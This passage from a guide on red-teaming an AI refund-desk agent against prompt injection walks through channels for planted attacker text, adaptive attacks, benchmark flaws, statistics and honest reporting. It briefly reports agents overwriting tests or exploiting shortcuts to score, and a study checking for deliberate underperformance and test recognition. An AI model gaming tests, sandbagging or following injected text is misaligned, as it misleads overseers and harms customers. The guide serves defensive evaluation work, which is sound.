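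The threat model then describes the attacker, here a customer who wants money, can place orders and send e-mails, and knows that a separate model reads them. The customer can't see the agent's standing instructions or log in as an employee.

The team should also decide in advance how many attacks to run, what counts as a successful one, and what result would delay the launch. Researchers call this preregistration. Without it, a team that gets a bad result may be tempted to dismiss the most successful attacks as unrealistic.

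### Where an attacker's text can enter

Next, the team lists every entry channel and marks the ones that the published suite covers. In this example, the suite plants attacks only in tool outputs:

| Channel | Who can write in it | Covered by the suite? |
|---|---|---|
| Order records, including delivery instructions | Customers | Yes |
| Updates from the courier's tracking service | The courier, or someone who has broken into its system | Yes |
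| E-mail text | Anyone | No |
| Attachments | Anyone | No |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, which may copy a customer's words | No |

The team has to build its own tests for the last three. It can check that the list is complete by extending the marker-phrase test from e-mail to every place where outsiders can write.

### Reproducing a known result

Before attacking its own agent, the team should run the published suite on an agent that has a published score and see whether it gets roughly the same result. A team using Inspect Evals' version of AgentDojo, for example, should compare its GPT-4o result with that version's 31.4%, not with the 47.69% that Debenedetti and colleagues reported. If the team got 3%, the most likely explanation would be a fault in its set-up, such as attack text that never reached the model. If that model is no longer available, the team needs a newer published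 result to compare with.

The company that serves the model can also cause a mismatch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form that behaves differently.

Once the baseline matches, the team can adapt the suite. A support agent has no bank statements to forward, so each attack needs a goal that makes sense for a refund desk. Suppose the team adapts 30 attack templates and puts each one in 10 customer e-mails, making 300 attacks. Because this is a new suite, its results aren't directly comparable with published scores.

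### Faults in tasks and scorers

Adapting a suite can introduce faults, and the original may already have some. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, provide a checklist for finding them. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. It also covers outcome validity, which means that the scorer reports a success only when the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

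Here are some of the faults that Zhu and colleagues describe, with a matching precaution for the refund test:

| Benchmark | Fault | Precaution in the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Correct answers stayed in memory, where agents could read them | Reset all orders and notes after each run |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything | Keep the scorer's files out of the agent's reach |
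| OSWorld | Live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | Use a frozen copy of the shop and the tracking service |
| τ-bench | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks | Include customers who deserve a refund |
| CVE-Bench, during development | The scorer counted a command in a log, even if it never ran | Check the refund queue, not what the agent says it did |

These benchmarks measure ability, so a scorer that is too generous makes an agent look better than it is. In an attack test, counting too many attacks as successful makes the agent look less robust than it is, and missing successful attacks makes it look more robust.

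Running two dummy agents before the real test can catch many of these faults. One does nothing, so its ASR and benign utility should both be zero. The other is a simple program that tries to carry out the attacker's goal in every case, so its ASR should be 100%. If it succeeds in only 240 of the 300 cases, the other 60 attacks can't succeed against any agent, or the scorer can't detect their success. Leaving them in would make every agent look more robust than it is. The second dummy is similar to the automatic solver that Zhu and colleagues recommend for showing that tasks are possible.

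### A safe copy of the production system

The team then builds a copy of everything customers use, including the same model from the same provider, the standing instructions, filters, tools, memory settings and retry limits. It replaces only what could do harm, so the customers are fictional, refunds go to a test ledger and no e-mail can leave the copy. When CAISI gave an agent command-line access, it took a similar precaution by running the agent in a container, a closed-off software environment.

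The team should record every replacement, because each one makes the test differ from production. It should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and keep full logs of each run. The International Network recommends starting with a few cases to catch bugs before running the full test.

The copy should look as much like real use as possible, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The logs might include a comment from the model that the orders look fake, but the model may also recognise the test without writing anything about it.

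If an employee has to approve refunds, the team should keep separate counts of the forbidden refunds the agent requests and the ones the employee approves. The results below count requests, so they measure the agent without the employee's review.

### The isolated reader off and on

The team runs all 300 attacks twice. With the reader switched off, the refund model reads each e-mail directly, and 84 attacks succeed (an ASR of 28%). With the reader on, 6 succeed (2%). These numbers are invented, like all the results for this agent.

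If the 300 trials are independent, the 95% interval for this 26-point drop runs from about 21 to 31 points, so chance doesn't plausibly explain it. This ablation is good evidence that the reader caused the drop. The 84 successes also show that the attacks can work on this agent, so the low ASR with the reader on isn't due to weak attacks.

The team should still check in the logs that nothing else changed. For example, if a filter for suspicious text runs only as part of the reader, switching the reader off would also remove the filter, and the 26 points would be the combined effect of both changes.

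### Attacks that the builders haven't seen

The engineers who built the agent may have read the suite and adjusted the reader until it stopped those attacks. The team therefore needs attacks that weren't used in development, preferably from someone who didn't build the agent.

CAISI followed this principle when developing attacks. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace tasks to develop the attacks, then measured the 81% ASR on workspace tasks they had set aside. The attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments, so their success didn't depend on details of the workspace.

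The International Network suggests, as a starting point, that defenders use 70% to 80% of test items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, plus a handful for initial exploration. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. In the refund test, the team should put all e-mails made from the same template in the same set. If it divided the 300 e-mails at random, almost every template would appear in both sets, and the final test would contain few new attacks.

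A defence that gives each action a risk score also needs a threshold above which it blocks the action. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a threshold still worked on outside data. Their guard, VISTA-Guard, protects agents from malicious tools that behave normally until the final step, when they do harm. It examines the agent's earlier interactions with the tool and the action the agent is about to take, then decides whether to allow that action.

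The researchers set the guard's threshold using 200 cases from their own benchmark, allowing the guard to block at most 5% of harmless actions. They then kept that threshold fixed and ran the guard on 1,040 harmful cases from two other benchmarks, with 17 kinds of tool new to the guard. It caught 99.52% of them, compared with 18.46% for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

Freezing the threshold kept the researchers from adjusting it to suit the new data. However, all 1,040 outside cases were harmful, so a guard that blocked every action would have caught 100%. The test therefore doesn't show how many harmless actions the guard would block outside the original benchmark. The 5% limit applied only to that benchmark, where it was based on 108 harmless cases.

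Yan and colleagues also tested VISTA-Guard on 9,216 harmful and harmless cases from outside the original benchmark. The best version let through only 2.4% of the harmful actions, but it blocked 25.5% of the harmless ones, up from 5.0% in the original benchmark. A company that relied on the 5.0% figure could block about five times as many legitimate actions as it expected.

The 99.52% is also an average over two sources of very different sizes. The guard caught every case from SafeToolBench but only 95.54% of those from ToolEmu. These rates imply that about 930 cases came from SafeToolBench and about 110 from ToolEmu, which accounted for all five misses. Yan and colleagues built their benchmark from existing test suites, not from records of real use, and they leave adaptive attackers for future work.

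### An attacker with a stated budget

Next, the team lets attackers adapt their attacks to the isolated reader. The team states the attackers' budget because the result depends heavily on how hard they try. Suppose the team uses an automated search with up to 50 practice messages per case, plus three people who each have two days. All the attackers know how the reader works and may use any channel in the threat model. For each of 300 cases, they submit one final attack, which the team runs once in a new session.

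With the reader on, 75 of the 300 final attacks succeed, an ASR of 25%. We score only the final attack so that each case has one scored attempt, as in the fixed suite. This probably understates the danger, since a real attacker whose practice message worked would keep the refund.

Here is what the team can conclude from each comparison:

| Comparison | ASRs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite, reader off and on | 28% and 2% | The reader stops most of these attacks |
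| Reader on, fixed suite and adaptive attack | 2% and 25% | Attackers with this budget do much better than the fixed suite |
| Fixed suite with reader off, adaptive attack with reader on | 28% and 25% | Nothing about the reader, because the attacks changed too |

To find out whether the reader is almost useless, as the last comparison suggests, the team must also run the adaptive attack with the reader off and give attackers the same budget to adapt to that version. If 80% of attacks succeeded without the reader, it would still prevent most of those, but if 25% did, it would make no measurable difference to these attackers.

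The team should also trace how each attack got through. Suppose 45 of the 75 successful attacks came through the reader's free-text note, 20 through delivery instructions and 10 through saved notes. Replacing the free-text note with fixed fields might stop many of the 45, but it would not stop the other 30.

It also helps to report results for each goal, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure. CAISI tested five goals, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing and deleting a user's files, and the average ASR was 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. That is still well below 100%, probably because some goals were much harder than others.

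No company can match the effort in a large public competition. One such competition involved more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Some families of attack used there often worked across models and scenarios, so they are a sensible place for a small team to start.

### How much 300 trials can show

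Suppose that none of the 300 fixed attacks had succeeded with the reader on. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials with no successes.

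But these 300 trials aren't independent, because they reuse 30 templates. If one e-mail with a certain template fails, the other nine with the same template probably will too. A standard approximation for clustered data is:

Effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per template (10), and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. When ρ is 0, the template makes no difference, and when ρ is 1, all ten trials of a template have the same result.

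| ρ | Effective trials | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If every attack fails, the team can't estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. A cautious team would therefore use the 10% bound. Running each template 100 times instead of 10 would give 3,000 trials, but if ρ were 1, the bound would still be 10%. Writing more templates would help much more.

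Clustering also affects how to read the 6 successes in 300 attempts, although the ASR is 2% however they are distributed. If they came from six different templates, each of those templates worked once in ten attempts. If they all came from one template, that template worked six times in ten, and an attacker who found it could keep using it.

With more data, the team can estimate how much attack templates differ. NIST AI 800-3 applies generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can estimate how difficult each test item is and divide the variation in results among its sources. The team could treat each attack template as a test item.

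These bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that the team sampled. For example, the 95% interval for the fixed suite with the reader on is about 1% to 4% if the trials are independent, but adaptive attackers succeeded 25% of the time. The adaptive result has a similar limit, since attackers with more time or better ideas might succeed more often.

### Effects on ordinary customers

The team also has to measure benign utility with the reader off and on. The test should include honest customers whose messages resemble attacks, such as one who truthfully says that an employee promised her a refund.

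Suppose the agent handles 180 of 200 ordinary requests correctly without the reader and 170 with it. Benign utility falls from 90% to 85%, but if we treat the two runs as separate samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 11.5. So the team can't tell whether the reader makes the agent less useful. The team would need about 700 requests in each run for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point loss. Using the same requests in both runs and comparing the results request by request could reduce that number.

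### When to test again

These results apply to version 12 of the agent. The team should rerun the fixed suite and the ordinary requests whenever it changes the model, a tool, the standing instructions or the memory settings. It should repeat the adaptive test after changes that give attackers new opportunities. For example, letting the agent read photographs of damaged goods would add an entry channel that none of the earlier attacks used.

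A provider can change how it serves a model without the company's knowledge. Running a small set of attacks and ordinary requests every week could reveal large shifts in behaviour, but a sample that small would miss subtle ones.

The 75 successful adaptive attacks should go into the fixed suite for regression testing. But once the engineers have used them to improve the agent, the next adaptive test will need new attacks.

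## How to report robustness claims

The household-goods company has now tested its own support agent. On version 12, 2% of attacks from the fixed suite succeeded, as did 25% of attacks adapted to the isolated reader. (All numbers here are invented.) The company's website already quotes an ASR of 2%, but that figure came from a different agent and a different suite. Because the new fixed-suite result is also 2%, the company could leave its website as it is, and customers couldn't tell which test the figure came from. To interpret it, they need to know what kind of claim it supports and how the testers got it.

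### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The agent reads e-mail in an isolated component, as some agents with low ASRs do | The feature exists and might help, but nobody has measured whether it does |
| Guarantee | Only an order number and choices from fixed lists can pass from an e-mail to the refund model | The property holds against every attack, provided that the listed assumptions are true |
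| Borrowed score | The agent's model had an ASR of 2% in the benchmark's own set-up | The model did this in that set-up, and may do better or worse in the product |
| Fixed-suite test | 2% of 300 attacks succeeded against version 12 | This version resists most of these attacks |
| Adaptive test | 25% of attacks succeeded when attackers knew the design and had a stated budget | Attackers with this budget succeed about this often, and others might do better |

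The guarantee in the table would require a redesign, because version 12 still passes a free-text note to the refund model.

The table doesn't rank the kinds of claim, and a company can combine them. For example, it could guarantee that the refund model can't take instructions from an e-mail, and also report how the model performed in tests with customers who lie, as long as it keeps the two claims separate.

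OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between comparing systems and testing safeguards. For a comparison, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To show that safeguards are sufficient, evaluators should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question, since a test that uses only simple prompts can't support a claim about stronger attacks.

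When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a custom scaffold for their attack. The scaffold kept a jailbreak in place from one turn to the next and applied it to malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts found a jailbreak that worked across those requests. OpenAI warns that evaluators can also overstate the danger by giving attackers an unrealistically large budget.

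### Ten facts to report

A test result needs ten facts beside it. Earlier results show how much each one can matter:

| Fact | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System version and configuration | QwQ-32B completed a memory attack in 10 of 10 runs with one limit on its working text and in 0 of 40 with another |
| Suite version | GPT-4o had an ASR of 47.69% in one version of AgentDojo and 31.4% in another |
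| Channels covered and not covered | DeepSeek Chat obeyed attacks in 0 of 24 runs through memory and 8 of 8 through a tool's output |
| Number of trials and attempts | Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen |
| Attacker's knowledge | The ASR against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence |
| Scorer | Llama-3.1-8B's robustness on InjecAgent could be 12% or 74%, depending on how the scorer treats invalid output |
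| Uncertainty | No successes in 300 attacks from 30 templates could still mean a true rate of 10% |
| Benign utility | IsolateGPT had an ASR of 0% but completed only 6.25% of ordinary tasks |
| Who ran the test | Three of the researchers behind AgentDyn had helped develop the defence that did best of the three compared |
| Date | The provider may have changed the model since, or attackers may have found new methods |

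A company that reports a score from another system should give the same facts about that system as it would for its own product, and list the known differences between the two. If it claims a guarantee, it should state the exact property, its assumptions and how it checked them. If it claims that its product resembles another system, it need only describe the shared feature and say that nobody has tested it in this product.

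The number of attempts is only part of an attacker's budget. OpenAI also lists turns, tokens, time and computing cost, and suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where possible. If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds independently with probability p, this cost is:

Expected cost per success = c ÷ p

An attack success rate that looks negligible to the company may be high enough to make fraud profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudulent e-mail costs 40 cents to write and send, and 2% of them succeed. Each success then costs the attacker $20 on average, so a refund of $60 would be profitable.

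It also helps to report whether attackers were still improving when their budget ran out. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. The support company could show whether its attackers were still improving by giving the adaptive ASR after 25 practice messages as well as after 50.

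The report should state how many of the scorer's results people checked and how many they changed. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would take. Its first results for GPT-5.4 implied about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers excluded successes that exploited shortcuts in the tests.

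### Four overclaims and how to correct them

The first three corrected claims below could each describe some version of the support agent. The fourth assumes the company has rebuilt the agent with CaMeL, the defence that plans each task before reading untrusted text.

| Overclaim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Aligned with AgentDojo" | "Our agent reads e-mail in a component without tools. Some agents with a similar component had low attack success rates on AgentDojo, but theirs restricted its output more than ours does. We have not run AgentDojo on our agent." |
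| "0% attack success" | "In September 2026, none of 300 e-mail attacks succeeded against version 12. They came from 30 templates, so the true rate for such attacks could be as high as 10%. We have not tested attackers who adapt." |
| "Built on a model that resists injection" | "Our agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. In published tests of other agents, overall attack success rates for this model ranged from 0% to 48.6%. We have not tested it with our own tools and memory." |
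| "Immune to prompt injection by design" | "Text in an e-mail can't add a step to the agent's plan, provided that every action goes through the interpreter and no e-mail reaches the planning model. Such text can still give the agent false information." |

A claim of "0% attack success" can be true and still mislead, because most readers will take it as a prediction about future attacks. An accurate report gives the result of a specific test and how far that result might be from the true rate.

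The range for Sonnet 4.6 comes from studies with different attacks and agents. If the company quotes only one study, it should choose the one whose channels and tools are closest to its own, even if another has a better score.

These corrections are longer than the original claims and much less useful for marketing. A company that doesn't have room for the accurate version of "aligned with AgentDojo" can leave the claim out.

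### A complete statement for the support agent

Before testing, the team wrote the claim that text from a customer doesn't cause version 12 to request a forbidden refund. The tests refuted it, so the company has to publish a rate instead. Here is a short statement with all ten facts, using the invented results and a few further invented details:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Main result | Attackers who knew how the agent's reader works got it to request a forbidden refund in 75 of 300 cases (25%). On a fixed suite, 6 of 300 attacks succeeded (2%). |
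| System | Support agent version 12, with the isolated reader and memory on, in a copy of the production system. The test log gives the model version and settings. |
| Suite | Refund suite version 1, with 30 templates adapted from a published suite and 10 e-mails per template. Our engineers saw it during development. Scores are not comparable with published ones. |
| Channels | Fixed suite: e-mail text. Adaptive test: e-mail text, delivery instructions and saved notes. |
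| Attempts | One scored attack per case. Adaptive attackers first had up to 50 automated practice messages per case, plus three people working for two days each. |
| Attackers' knowledge | Adaptive attackers knew how the reader works. They could not see the standing instructions or log in as employees. |
| Scorer | A program checked the refund queue for requests that our rules forbid. |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals: 20% to 30% for the adaptive test and 1% to 4% for the fixed suite, if cases are independent. Shared templates could make the second range wider. |
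| Benign utility | The agent handled 170 of 200 ordinary requests correctly (85%), compared with 180 (90%) with the reader off. |
| Tester and date | Our own security team, 14–25 September 2026. Nobody outside the company has checked the results. |
| Not tested | Attachments, the courier's tracking updates, messages in languages other than English, attackers with larger budgets, and how often employees approve forbidden requests. |

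The company puts the 25% first in its main result because customers who want money have a reason to adapt. If it put the 2% first, readers in a hurry might expect that rate from such customers.

Attachments are on the "not tested" line because the team checked the logs and found that none of the final attacks had used one. The rules of the adaptive test allowed attachments, but allowing a channel isn't evidence that anybody tried it.

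The "not tested" line should name specific things. A customer who learns that the company hasn't tested attachments can ask for that test or turn attachments off, while a general warning that no test is perfect would apply to every product. When the company releases version 13, it should keep this statement with its date and version number, and mark it as describing an older system.

### Existing reporting standards

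Several research groups have published reporting standards, but most of these standards describe benchmarks rather than products. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. One field explains how to interpret the scores, and another lists out-of-scope uses, which are applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark.

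The out-of-scope field could be a good place to warn companies against relying on scores measured on other systems. An attack suite's card might state that a result applies only to the tested agent and the listed channels. The example cards are less specific. The card for BBQ, a test of social bias, lists the out-of-scope use as "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is sensible advice but doesn't help a reader decide what conclusions a BBQ score supports.

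To try out the form, Sokol and colleagues used a language model to draft 100 cards from published papers. They interviewed 10 benchmark users, most of whom said such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. Many wanted an example of an input and output. Of the 25 benchmark authors who responded, only 10 said their card was correct or needed only minor clarifications, so a company should check an automatically drafted card before publishing it. The study doesn't show whether cards would help people who buy AI products, since eight of the 10 users were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

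The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 13 items on reporting:

- Four cover publishing the data and code and preventing the test from leaking into models' training.
- Two cover which ability the benchmark measures and why its tasks measure it.
- Three cover known flaws, attempts to fix them, and their effect on scores.
- Four cover statistical significance, guidance on interpretation, and comparison with suitable baselines.

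Eight of the ten benchmarks assessed didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. The items on flaws are the easiest to apply to a product. For instance, if the support company can't check the scorer on all 300 attacks, it can check a random sample by hand and use the errors to estimate how far off the ASR might be.

OpenAI's guidance comes closest to what a product claim needs, because it treats the tools, scaffold and safeguards as part of the tested system. It recommends that reports describe the claim, tasks, system, budget and methods used to get the best performance. It also recommends explaining how evaluators looked for problems such as faulty tasks or a model that detects it is being tested.

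For example, Apollo Research, in work cited by OpenAI, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in control cases. Apollo reported both findings, so readers can see the good result and a reason for caution.

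However, OpenAI's closing list of details doesn't include statistical uncertainty or benign utility, so a defence that blocks everything could look excellent in a report that followed the list. The list is also subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which is reasonable but leaves much to the developer's judgement. OpenAI also has an interest here, because outside evaluators test its models.

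Many developers publish a system card with a new model, reporting its abilities, risks and safety tests. For a company that builds a product on the model, the card's attack results are borrowed scores, measured on a different system. They can be useful if the card gives the number of attempts, the channels the attackers used and the safeguards that were on. Even a detailed card can't show how the model behaves with the household-goods company's notes and refund tool, because the developer has never tested that combination.

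### What US law requires

In the United States, a company that makes an unsupported claim may also be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising says that companies need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it (FTC, 1984). This applies to both express and implied claims, if they are a reasonable interpretation of the advertisement. A company that claims "tests prove" something must have at least that level of proof.

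A company that had no reasonable basis for a claim when it made the claim has broken the law, even if it runs the test afterwards. The FTC may consider the later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be.

The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* also lists misrepresenting the level or type of evidence as an unlawful practice. This could apply to the claim "aligned with AgentDojo" if customers reasonably took it to mean the company had run the benchmark. For claims about a product's safety features, the notice requires scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively. It doesn't settle whether resistance to prompt injection counts as a safety feature.

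The FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, describes a case very similar to the household-goods company's use of a borrowed score. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers. According to the complaint, the company hadn't built or trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people or ChatGPT.

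The students published separate results for academic and non-academic text, and the FTC alleges that Workado based its 98.3% claim only on the academic results. On a mix of non-academic human and AI text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado hadn't tested the detector on the kind of text its customers usually submitted.

The model was the same in both settings and only the inputs changed, but that was enough to make the advertised number badly wrong. More relevant results were already public, and Workado could have found the problem by reading the rest of the students' results.

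Workado settled the case, so the complaint's claims remain allegations. Under the FTC's final order, the company may make claims about its detectors' effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), which explains the proposed order, adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A statement like the support agent's would be one way to describe the evidence.

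An earlier case dealt more directly with resistance to attack. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and claimed that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. The proposed settlement barred IntelliVision from making claims about detecting such tricks unless it had competent and reliable testing to support them.

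The FTC also used a public benchmark as evidence against IntelliVision. The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but its algorithm wasn't among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of December 2023, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool, because the case had rested on how customers might misuse the product. But the lawyer DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency still pursues unsupported performance claims. Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the same rules apply when the customer is another business, and that a vendor that supplies deceptive marketing material can be liable when another company uses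 it. A firm that sells support agents to shops should therefore be careful about the security claims it gives those shops to repeat.

None of these cases involved prompt injection, so it is uncertain how much testing the FTC would expect for a claim about it. Fleischaker recommends that a company keep test records from the time it makes the claim.

### Secrecy, cost and headline numbers

Companies sometimes object that publishing weaknesses helps attackers, and this is partly true. A statement that nobody has tested attachments, for example, could show an attacker where to start. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for benchmark cards. They propose alerting a card's owner to changes and having someone review them, which protects against tampering but not against an attacker who reads the card.

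A company can reduce the risk of helping attackers by publishing the kinds of attack and their success rates, but not the attack text or the details of flaws it hasn't fixed. It can give serious customers more detail in confidence. If it considers even the list of untested channels too sensitive to publish, it should limit its public claim to the channels it tested. Withholding the list offers little protection, because attackers can try an untested channel such as attachments anyway, and customers who don't know about the gap can't prepare for it.

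Small teams can rarely pay for skilled attackers, but without an adaptive test they can still describe their design accurately, label a borrowed score as borrowed, or run a fixed suite. A fixed suite can be cheap to run, although adapting the cases to a product takes staff time. When the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis for a claim, it considers the cost of getting evidence and the consequences if the claim is false. A small company may therefore be allowed to do less testing, but it still can't claim tests it never ran.

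Very small tests also support only weak security claims. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) suggests that five to ten of a team's own tasks are enough to start comparing coding models. This is reasonable for ordinary tasks, where success or failure is common. But if ten independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 26%. The team can report that all ten attacks failed, but it shouldn't claim "0% attack success".

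The last objection is that buyers will read only the headline number, however careful the rest of the statement is. Microsoft's article describes managers who require everyone to use the model at the top of a leaderboard without first trying it on the team's own work. A company that honestly reports 25% could lose customers to a competitor that advertises 0% after an easier test.

The headline itself has to include the most important limits, because a longer statement won't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a safety score also state what it measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested. For the support agent, the company can fit most of this in one sentence: "In our September 2026 tests, attackers who knew the design got version 12 to request a forbidden refund in 25% of cases; we have not tested attachments." It can link this sentence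 to the full statement.

A buyer who sees "0% attack success" on the front page is unlikely to look for the exceptions in the terms of service. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on a related problem, AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals. The proposal doesn't cover security claims, but DiResta reports that it would require disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, not buried in the terms of service.

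Buyers can also give companies a reason to publish more. If a large customer asks every supplier for the same ten facts, the competitor with the 0% has to reveal that it tested only against a fixed suite of attacks, and the two products become easier to compare. The numbers would still come from different tests, so the customer might need to run the same adaptive test on both agents before choosing.
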